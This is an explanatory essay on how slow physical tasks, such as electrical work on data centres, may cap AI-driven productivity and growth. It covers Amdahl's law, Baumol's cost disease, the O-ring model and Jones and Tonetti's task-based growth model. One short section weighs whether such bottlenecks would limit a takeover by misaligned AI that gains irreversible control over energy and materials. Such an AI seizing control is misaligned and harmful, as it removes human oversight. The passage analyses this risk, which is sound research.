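# Bottleneck tasks as a limit on how fast AI can act in the physical world

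## What it means for one task to hold back the rest

A bottleneck task is a step in production whose limited supply or quality restricts the output of the whole process, however good the other steps become. The idea is old in economics and computer engineering, but AI has made it more important, because AI now does much cognitive work well while many physical steps, such as wiring a building or repairing a pump, still need people. If these steps are bottlenecks, AI could become far more capable while factories, power plants and whole economies speed up only a little.

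Data centres are the warehouse-sized buildings in which AI systems run. Even if software could produce a complete design for one in a minute, electricians would still have to install the wiring. Fore (2026), in *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat*, reports that one site can need up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, and that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the construction cost. (The figure comes from the electricians' union, which has an interest in it.) An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four to five years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has named the shortage of electricians as the main problem slowing the company's data centre expansion in the United States. It is less clear whether the shortage has already delayed the largest projects. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved completion dates for OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to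 2028, partly because of a labour shortage, but Oracle disputed the report. In September 2026, data centre projects were still driving up wages in the skilled trades, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*.

### Tasks and substitution

In economics, a task is a step of production that a person or machine can perform. Automation moves a task from people to machines or software. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which requires design, the manufacture of the chip, battery and screen, assembly, quality control, transport and retail. Different workers or machines can do each task. For example, craft workers, low-skilled workers, robots, or people using computerised equipment can do the assembly.

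Two inputs are complements when production needs them together, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Acemoglu and colleagues treat workers and machines as perfect substitutes within a single task, so a robot that could pull cable would do the electrician's job. Substitution across tasks is much harder, since ten thousand extra floor plans do not replace a metre of cable. Producers can therefore relieve a bottleneck either by putting a machine on the task or by rearranging production so that it needs less of the task.

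The elasticity of substitution, written σ, puts a number on how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two inputs, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If electricians become 10% dearer relative to prefabricated parts, and builders respond by using 5% fewer electricians per part, σ is about 0.5. The standard formula for output Y from two equally weighted inputs, here design (D) and wiring (W), is

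Y = [½·D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·W^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of D × W, and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of D and W. In this example, both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Wiring then stays fixed while design grows.

| σ | Output with 100 times the design | Output with a million times the design |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | about 500,000 |
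| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

If design and wiring are perfect substitutes, the fixed supply of wiring hardly matters. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1, the fixed supply holds output back, but output still rises without limit as design increases. If the two must be used in fixed proportions, extra design adds nothing to output. Output has a ceiling only when σ is below 1, where no input can entirely replace another and the scarcest task is what economists call a weak link.

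The ceiling depends heavily on σ. In this example it is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore proves that a limit exists, but not that anyone will reach it soon. The value of σ also differs between a single project and a whole economy. A building must have wiring, so its σ is close to 0, whereas an economy can shift towards products that use fewer electricians, so its σ is higher.

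### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers arrived at a similar ceiling by counting time. Let p be the share of a job's total time that goes to the steps someone manages to speed up, and let s be the factor by which those steps get faster. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new duration, which is the unchanged part, 1 − p, plus the shortened part, p/s. If machines take over steps that used to fill 90% of the time and do them ten times faster than people did, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. If they do them a hundred times faster, the job goes 9.2 times faster. However fast the machines get, the speedup cannot exceed 10, because the steps that filled the other 10% of the time take as long as before. Automating steps that filled 99% of the time would raise that limit to 100. Once the machines are fast, most of the remaining gain comes from automating more steps.

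The same calculation applies to cost. If electrical work really makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre, then making everything else free would cut the total cost by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.2.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equation. He was arguing against the hope that running many processors in parallel would give enormous gains. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data-management "housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and the work seemed to be sequential. Computers could therefore reach only five to seven times the ordinary rate, however many processors they had.

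*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three programs at Sandia National Laboratories on a machine with 1,024 processors. These results seemed to break Amdahl's law, since the programs had a sequential share of 0.4% to 0.8%, for which the formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. The formula is correct, but it assumes a job of fixed size, and people with a bigger computer run bigger problems. In these programs the parallel work had grown with the machine, while the sequential parts, such as loading the program, had stayed the same.

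Gustafson's reply applies to physical work only where the slow part stays the same size as the job grows. If design were free, a builder could test a thousand layouts and put up a better data centre with no more wiring than before. But a second data centre needs a second set of cables, so Amdahl's version is the right one when the goal is more buildings.

### Baumol's cost disease and Moravec's paradox

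In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) split the economy into a "progressive" sector, where output per worker grows faster, and a "non-progressive" one, where it grows more slowly, as the article *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* explains. The two sectors compete for workers, so wages rise in both. In the slow sector, wages rise faster than output per worker, so prices rise. If buyers still want the product, the slow sector takes a growing share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

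*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in the AI magazine The Gradient, uses an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings to illustrate how one task can hold back the rest. If writing becomes 100 times faster, the economy perhaps doubles. One way to get that answer is to suppose that there are 100 workers, half in each trade, and that customers want the two products in fixed proportion. After the change, one writer is enough and the other 99 people build. Output of both products roughly doubles, and construction rises from half of all work to 99%. Amdahl's formula with p = 0.5 and s = 100 also gives an increase of 1.98 times.

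In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus studied US industry data for 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices rose in technologically stagnant sectors, as Baumol predicted. But those sectors' relative real output fell, which suggests that buyers shifted at least a little away from what had become more expensive, and that real economies are less rigid than the example with 100 workers.

Computing has improved far more than overall productivity. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. In Jones's chart, information technology stays below 5% of US value added from 1985 to 2025, because prices fell about as fast as use spread. Software alone is about 2% of the US economy (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade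 or two at least*, 2026). By Amdahl's law, free software would make the economy about 2% larger, at least until people found new uses for it.

The usual guide to which tasks will be slow is Moravec's paradox, which holds that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. The computer scientist Hans Moravec and others noticed in the late 1980s that computers did well on intelligence tests but badly at things any small child can do. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models now solve olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level but cannot write the answer down with a pencil. The same split appears within physical work. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that robots that can do a backflip still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

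Moravec's paradox is a somewhat doubtful forecasting tool. AI researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will come next, as AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes, and people tend to remember the examples that fit. Recognising faces is effortless for people and was long hard for computers, but phones now do it routinely. Still, the paradox gives a reason to expect the remaining human tasks to be physical, and economists have begun to build it into their models. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that machines will next take over the tasks where, on average, human labour costs most. People would then keep the tasks they do comparatively cheaply, which makes those tasks harder to automate at a profit but also less of a burden until they are automated.

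### Three claims and the argument behind them

Writers on AI use this reasoning to support three different claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The broadest claim is that slow tasks will keep AI from producing explosive economic growth, meaning growth about ten times faster than today's, or growth whose rate keeps rising. This claim covers everything people spend money on, including nursing and schools. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification and the internet spread. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

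A narrower claim concerns how fast anyone could build factories, power plants and robots, a pace that depends much less on schools. The AI writer Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, grants that automating 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires could fall far short of automating all of it, since the last 1% could hold up everything else. He adds that only a small set of activities would need to be fully automated, such as developing better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. These activities could feed one another and expand quickly while most of the economy went on much as before. He lists misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) controlling dangerous amounts of material and energy as one possible result.

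In a takeover, AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse, whether or not people survive. Slow physical steps limit a takeover only if it depends on them. Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI while delaying the benefits, because damage to one link can bring down the chain. His example is a person who uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Sabotage alone would not give an AI control, though, and an AI that meant to stay in control would need a continuing supply of electricity and spare parts.

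All three claims rest on one argument, with a different goal filled in:

1. The goal needs a full set of steps.
2. At least one physical step stays slow, or stays in human hands.
3. Nobody can bypass that step, replace it, or speed it up by adding people.

If the premises hold, the slow step limits how fast the whole process can run, but that limit may still be far above the current speed. If people keep doing the work that takes up a tenth of a process's time today, the process can still run up to ten times faster than it does now.

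The following sections test each premise. The first applies most strictly where a single failure ruins the product, as in the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, and less strictly where the goal can be reached without some of the steps. The second depends on what machines can do, and at present the evidence supports the case for a bottleneck. When Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) asked the makers of two leading humanoid robots whether their machines could handle any staircase or doorway, one replied "Not reliably" and the other did not think the problem was totally solved.

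The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and data centres show how much that premise depends on the time allowed. The industry can buy chips and land, but experienced electricians take years to train, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* observes. US applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from roughly 70,000 to 120,000 between 2022 and 2024, according to Fore, and far exceeded the number of places, so the shortage is not due to a lack of willing people. The workforce does grow over a longer period. The union branch near Washington, D.C., which serves the densest cluster of data centres in the world, has doubled its membership since 2018.

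In the short run, spending more mostly shifts a shortage elsewhere. *Exploding number of AI data center build-outs delay Texas housing projects* (Tom's Hardware) reports that data centres in Texas pay electricians 75% more than home builders do, and that new homes there now take two months longer to finish. Data centre developers are also trying to get around obstacles by turning to technologies they once considered too unwieldy, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Amdahl expected computer engineers to find ways around bottlenecks too. He wrote that it was hard to foresee how they would get past a given one, because an easy one would already be gone, but that they had got past each one so far.

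## The O-ring model: when one poor step spoils the product

Amdahl's law accounts for how long each step takes. A step can also hold a process back by going wrong, and then speeding up the other steps does not help. Kremer (1993) modeled such processes in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because it launched at a temperature at which one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned. Kremer used the model to study the gap between rich and poor countries, and economists have since added machines to his formula.

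### Multiplying qualities

In Kremer's model, a firm makes its product in n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task, on average. A q of 0.95 may describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always leaves a small flaw that takes 5% off the price. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

Y = n · B · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

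where B is output per worker when everybody performs perfectly. Multiplying in this way assumes that one worker's mistakes have nothing to do with another's.

If twenty steps each succeed 99% of the time, about 82% of the products come out good. At 95% per step, about 36% do.

| Success rate per step | Good products, 20 steps | Good products, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
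| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A step here means a separate thing that can go wrong, not a single movement. Kremer notes that a waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three tasks (order, food, bill) with a q of about 0.99 each. The yield is about 0.97 either way, so dividing a job into more steps does not lower it.

Within one run of the process, quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for one good one. Kremer illustrates a bottleneck with an economy in which the quality of everyone's work halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, since ½ × ½ = ¼. The reward for being good at any other task also falls by 75%, so people invest less in the skills for those tasks, and output falls further.

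Because the steps' success rates multiply, improving one step raises the yield more when the others are more reliable. When the other nineteen steps run at 95%, raising the last one by a percentage point adds about 0.4 points to the yield. When the others run at 99%, it adds about 0.8. In 2015 the economist David Autor applied this to automation, writing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the passage.

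### Where a worker's spare hours go

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker's limited time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out their model. A worker has h hours to spread over n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. The best plan is to spread the hours evenly, so each task has quality a·h/n. The firm can also rent a machine for any task, which delivers a fixed quality θ at a fixed price. If machines take over k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the n − k that are left, and output becomes

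Y = θᵏ · (a·h / (n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker can do the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Output can therefore rise even if the machine does its task somewhat worse than the worker did.

Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks in an eight-hour day, and the resulting quality is defined as 1. The day's output sells for $100. Machines of the same quality, θ = 1, then take over the tasks one at a time.

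| Tasks done by machines | Hours per remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | $100 |
| 1 | 2⅔ | 1.33 | $237 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $400 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | $400 |
| 4 | none | none | $100 |

The first machine adds $137, the second $163 and the third nothing, though all three are equally good. A machine's value on one task therefore depends on who or what does the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual "exposure" indices, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate how many workers machines will displace.

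Adoption can also come in jumps. Suppose each machine rents for $145 a day. One machine adds only $137, but two together add $300 and cost $290, so the firm rents both or neither. If the machines are slightly worse, with θ = 0.98, two of them add only $284 and the firm rents none. At θ = 0.99 they add $292, so the firm rents both, and a 1% improvement in the machines has nearly quadrupled output.

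Pay can rise under partial automation for the reason Autor gave. In the example, a worker who is 10% more productive adds $46 to the day's output before any automation and $84 once two machines are at work, so firms have reason to pay more for skill. But Imas points out that if customers buy little more when the price drops, the firm needs fewer workers, even if each has become more valuable. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

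The weakest part of the model is its assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. In the table, someone with a whole day for one task does it four times as well as before. That may be roughly right for a lawyer preparing a negotiation, but a technician who already gets 99% of joints right can barely improve, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The field evidence from manual work is about speed. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job of scanning purchases and taking payment and one in which they only scanned. They scanned over 10% faster in the second job. That supports the idea that relief from one task improves another, but the gain is far smaller than those in the table.

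The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas imagines a $10 million investment that automates one task. The firm still needs the worker if nineteen other tasks remain, but it saves the entire wage if the automated task was the last one. He therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants. A reader commenting on his essay added that a worker in a job with many complementary tasks may become steadily more valuable until the last task is automated, and then suddenly lose the job.

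### Why neighbouring steps go together

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, tasks have no order. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) put tasks in sequence and ask when a firm should let AI run several in a row while a person checks only the last. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so the steps' success rates, q₁ to qₙ, multiply. If the chain fails, the AI tries again. When one check takes time t, the expected human time per finished chain is t / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ).

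Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm judges each step separately, the first two are faster by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Giving AI all three and checking once takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 units. The firm should give AI the second step even though AI is bad at it, because stopping for a person in the middle would take more time than the extra failures.

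That chain succeeds only about one time in four. It is still cheaper than leaving the first two steps to a person, because the only added cost of a failed attempt is another check. That is realistic for a report or a piece of code, but in a workshop, failure also uses up material. If each failed attempt spoiled goods worth a little over 7 units, the chain would become the more expensive option. Chains of unreliable steps should therefore spread much later in physical work than in office work, even at the same success rates.

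The order of steps can determine whether a firm uses AI. In another of their examples, AI does fairly well on two of four steps. If those two steps alternate with the hard ones, the cheapest plan is to do everything by hand, at a cost of 28. If they are adjacent, a single check covers both, and using AI lowers the cost to 24.2.

To see whether real work looks like this, Demirer and colleagues took the task lists in O\*NET, the US database of occupations. They combined human ratings of which tasks AI could do and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use AI for. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to supply it. They also used business processes that practitioners had documented in order. In both sources, the steps that AI performs sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance. AI is more likely to perform a similar step in workflows where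 it also performs the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, AI does less of the work where those steps are scattered. These are correlations from the early use of AI, mostly in office work, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms decide on each task separately.

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* finds a similar pattern when doing one task makes a person better at the next, as it often does. In one example, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing and the programmer debugs unfamiliar code at half the speed, debugging fills the whole day and AI saves no time. Automating the debugging as well frees the entire day. Trammell shows that, in general, automating the first few tasks in a cluster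 yields little or nothing, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks yields much more. The same could easily be true on a building site, where the person who laid a cable will usually find a fault in it fastest.

Trammell expects a further gain if machines can learn from one task to the next as workers do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its simulations, using data from one task to help machines with others gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its long-run pace. Automation still advances roughly linearly in the logarithm of time, with about as much progress between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10, and people keep doing a long tail of tasks.

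### Reliability before skill

Average skill is a poor guide to how useful a machine is when it works alone. Two robots could each average a 95% success rate across the twenty steps of a job. If the first succeeds 95% of the time at every step, it finishes 36% of its products. If the second is perfect at nineteen steps but cannot do the twentieth, it finishes none. With a person doing the twentieth step, however, the second robot is much more useful than the first.

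Errors already add up in software. *GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on AI agents in clinical care, reports that 97.08% of the agents' workflow calls to outside systems succeeded. If failures were independent, a job that needs five such calls would succeed about 86% of the time, and one that needs ten about 74%.

The gains from better machines come late for the same reason, so someone who saw only finished products would see little progress for years and then a sudden success. On a job of 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% is a major engineering achievement because it halves the failures, but the machine will still almost never complete the job. Raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing the job from 37% to 90%.

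How sudden the change looks depends on what one measures. A machine that is 90% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 99% reliability the number rises to 69, and at 99.9% to 693. Progress by this measure is steady, because each tenfold cut in the failure rate lets the machine handle jobs about ten times longer. An economy contains jobs of every length, so machines would cross the threshold for different products at different times. The O-ring model therefore gives good reason to expect jumps in a single factory or trade, but much less reason to expect one in the economy as a whole.

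Kremer's model also suggests that machines less reliable than people should first take over simple products, such as textiles, because more can go wrong in making complex ones, such as aircraft, which therefore need more reliable workers. Within one production line, machines should take the early stages first. A mistake at the end destroys everything that has gone into the product, so the most reliable worker belongs there. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. If people are still the most reliable workers, they will keep final assembly and the last inspection longest.

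### When multiplication is the wrong assumption

The 36% in the first table holds only if nobody notices a mistake until the end and nobody can put it right. Most factories do better than that. For the same twenty steps at 95%, the amount of work behind each good product depends heavily on how the factory deals with failure:

| What happens when a step fails | Steps performed per good product |
|---|---|
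| The fault shows only at the end, and work starts again | 55.8 |
| An inspector finds it at once and scraps the product | 35.8 |
| An inspector finds it at once and someone redoes the step | 21.1 |

With perfect inspection and easy rework, a 5% failure rate adds 5% more work, and failures across steps add up instead of multiplying. This is a strong objection to treating every physical process as an O-ring process, because an imprecise machine that reliably catches its own mistakes can be as useful as a precise one. But if only people can judge whether a weld is sound, inspection becomes the bottleneck task.

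Redundancy can also keep one failed step from spoiling the product. Two independent attempts, each with a 95% chance of success, both fail only 0.25% of the time. If each of twenty steps gets two such attempts, all twenty steps succeed 95% of the time, compared with 36% when each step gets one. Kremer allows for this case too. With a backup pilot in the cockpit, the skills of the two pilots no longer simply multiply, and quantity partly replaces quality.

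Backups help less when they fail for the same reason. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of software agents, warns that this can happen when two providers use the same model and data. Robots running identical software may well have the same problem. If a fifth of each machine's failures happen at the same moment as its partner's, the twenty pairs all succeed only about 79% of the time. In a process without backups, shared causes can help, because they concentrate the mistakes on fewer products. A robot that fails at all twenty steps on one product in twenty, and at none on the rest, still gets 95% of products right.

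Multiplication is therefore a good approximation when faults stay hidden, when nobody can undo them, or when the product has only one chance to work. The Challenger launch is a clear case. Pouring the foundations of a power plant comes close, as do some steps in chipmaking, where a hidden flaw may show only in the finished chip. Multiplication is a very poor approximation for packing boxes. Most construction and repair work lies in between, since an electrician can usually test a circuit and rewire it, with some delay.

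### A limit on quality and a limit on quantity

The weak links in the previous section limit quantity, so training more electricians would relieve a shortage of wiring. In the O-ring model, there may be plenty of workers, but the quality of their work on each product is the problem. Adding workers with the same skill does not raise the share of products that come out good.

In Kremer's model, firms can still raise the number of good products by repeating the whole process as often as they like. A firm with a 36% yield can start 2.8 times as many products and throw the bad ones away. If AI and robots made materials, energy and machine time very cheap, that waste might hardly matter, and poor quality alone would not stop mass production, though it would still rule out anything that has to work the first time.

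The waste matters when each attempt uses something scarce. If every unit needs an hour of an electrician's time and only 36% of units work, each working unit takes 2.8 hours of electricians' time. Unreliable machines elsewhere on the line then make the shortage of electricians almost three times as severe, even if the electricians never make a mistake.

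## The weak-link model of growth and what it predicts

A shortage of electricians can delay a data centre, but a whole economy has thousands of tasks, and machines take over more of them every year. How fast the economy grows depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold everything else back and how soon machines take them over.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. Their idea that growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve builds on Baumol's cost disease, according to *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. Growth could still explode in their model if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. But the model could not give realistic dates, because they kept the productivity of people and machines at each task constant and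 assumed a pace of automation.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lets productivity and automation change over time and fits the model to US data. Its numbers have changed a good deal between drafts. The numbers below are from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless another date is given. Jones's slides of 1 May have newer simulation results.

### An economy as a list of tasks

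The model starts from two equations:

Y = Z · [∫ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Yᵢ = mᵢ·Kᵢ + hᵢ·Lᵢ

The first equation extends the earlier formula for combining design and wiring from two inputs to a continuous range of tasks. The integral sums over these tasks, αᵢ is the importance of task i, and Z covers productivity that belongs to no particular task, such as better organisation. In the second equation, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and mᵢ and hᵢ are the amounts of task i that one unit of capital and one unit of labour can do, respectively. The plus sign makes machines and people perfect substitutes within a task, while the tasks themselves are complements.

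A firm gives a task to machines when they do more of it per dollar than people do:

mᵢ / r ≥ hᵢ / w

where r is the cost of renting a unit of capital and w is the wage. Suppose an electrician costs $50 an hour and connects 10 sockets, so each socket costs $5. A robot that rents for $80 an hour takes over once it can connect 16. If the electrician's wage rises to $64, the robot needs to manage only 12.5. Progress elsewhere in the economy, by raising wages, can therefore push a stubborn task towards automation even if the robots for it improve very little.

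Under this rule, if machines improve smoothly, a firm switches to them exactly when both methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the robot keeps improving much faster than the electrician would have.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the list of tasks never changes. They treat an invention as a new procedure for an old task, so farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-steered tractor. This assumption keeps the model simple, but it leaves out work that did not exist before, such as repairing computers, and it means the economy in the model can never drop a task.

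### Spreading machines thinner

Automating more tasks has a drawback, because it spreads the existing machines more thinly. Consider an economy with 100 equally important tasks, where 100 machines are spread evenly over half of them and 100 workers over the other half. Each task then has either two machines or two workers. If machines take over ten more tasks but nobody builds new machines, each automated task has only 1.67 machines, while each human task has 2.5 workers.

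The model tracks this through "effective" capital, B·K, and "effective" labour, A·L. If β is the share of tasks that machines do, and productivity is the same across the tasks in each group, then

B = Z · m · (1/β)^(1/(1−σ))

A = Z · h · (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.3, automating 60 tasks instead of 50 lowers B by 23% and raises A by 38%. B falls by a larger percentage than the number of machines per task, because more of the product now depends on the same machines.

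This helps to explain why B fell by 1.0% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023, even though computers improved by many orders of magnitude. A rose by 2.3% a year over the same period. The economist Alwyn Young had already found a similar pattern in 2025. In the model, B can fall when firms automate and so spread their capital over more tasks.

AI would spread machines more thinly across tasks in the same way. Software can make it profitable to automate a thousand more physical tasks, but it does not supply the machines to do them. In the simulations below, the economy invests a fixed 20% of its output, so output limits how fast it can add machines.

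### What an unlimited supply of one thing is worth

The model gives a simple answer to the question of how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed.

Sort the tasks into those that become infinitely productive and all the rest. Raising output to the power (σ−1)/σ turns it into a sum with one term for each group. In competitive markets, a group's fraction of that sum equals its share of total costs, so the improved tasks contribute s and the others contribute 1 − s. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The improved tasks therefore drop out, and 1 − s of the original sum remains. Undoing the exponent gives

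new output / old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.3, the outer exponent is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Perfect software would therefore raise output by 0.9%, less than half the 2% that Amdahl's law gave. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti start from labour's two-thirds share of GDP and suppose that half of it pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer. That makes s one third and the gain 19% (the March text gives 18%). Even if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for 95% of costs, output would rise to only about 3.6 times its original level.

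The answers depend enormously on σ:

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is the limit in Amdahl's law. The 19% figure also appears in Jones's article of summer 2026, but according to Conversable Economist, the cognitive work that AI replaces there makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for half the economy if σ is 0.2, so quite different assumptions can produce the same figure.

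A gain of 19% is small for infinite productivity, but spread over ten years it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual US rate for a decade. Most economists' estimates of AI's effect over the next ten years are lower. Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, estimated 0.7.

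The formula also leaves out any work that people who used to do cognitive tasks do afterwards, because it holds the output of all the other tasks fixed. This makes the gain look too small. Suppose these people all moved into the remaining human tasks, did them as well as the people already there, and had previously earned the same pay. The labour on those tasks would double, and the first equation would then give a gain of about 48%. Retraining half the workforce as electricians and nurses would take years, so 19% is closer to the immediate effect and 48% to what might follow. The full model lets workers move, which is why A rises when machines take over more tasks.

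### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti used official US accounts of output, labour and capital to find out how much past growth came from automation. The data cover 1950 to 2023 for private business as a whole, 1950 to 2021 for agriculture, and 1987 to 2017 for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. They set σ at 0.3, drawing on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour.

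Jones and Tonetti also needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, which no statistical office records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks per sector, all of which people were doing at the start of the period, and to estimate how far each task was automated at various dates. They then took an unweighted average of these estimates. In private business, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This is equivalent to automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

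The last assumption, based on Moravec's paradox, is that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average human task. If so, automating 1.7% of human tasks a year frees at least 1.7% of workers to move to the remaining tasks. By the formula for A, that alone raises A by at least 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. In the data, A grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves at most −0.1% a year for all other sources of productivity growth combined, including people getting better at their tasks.

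That result is less harsh than it sounds, because the official figures already exclude the effect of better education and the result concerns how well people do a task without machines. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing how well a graduate of today and one from 1950 would write essays or invert matrices without a computer. They doubt that today's graduate would do much better.

Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 1.2% a year over the period. People contributed almost nothing to this growth, so machines must account for nearly all of it. On average, 35% of income went to machines, so they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

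Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had never automated anything beyond the third of tasks that machines did in 1950, while those machines kept improving at the historical rate. Productivity growth in private business would have been 87% lower. The improvements would have made the machines' tasks so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost zero, instead of reaching 42%, and further improvement would have hardly mattered. In the sectors where the freeze on automation starts in 1987, productivity growth would have been between 20% lower (computers) and 57% lower (motor vehicles). In agriculture, where the freeze starts in 1950, it would have been 28% lower.

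For AI, this suggests that improving machines at tasks they already do adds less and less, and that long-run growth comes from extending them to new tasks. The data may not support this firmly, because they rely on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half that estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The March version gives no figure for the effect of the freeze in that case. In the slides that Jones and Tonetti presented in January, which set σ at 0.5, halving the rate still left a loss of 45%.

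The task lists also contain only work that people already did decades ago, so they miss the human jobs that machines have since created. The 81% figure therefore probably overstates how automated the economy is.

Much of the movement between drafts comes from σ, which Jones and Tonetti lowered from 0.5 to 0.3:

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Minimum lead of machines over people, per year | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
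| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
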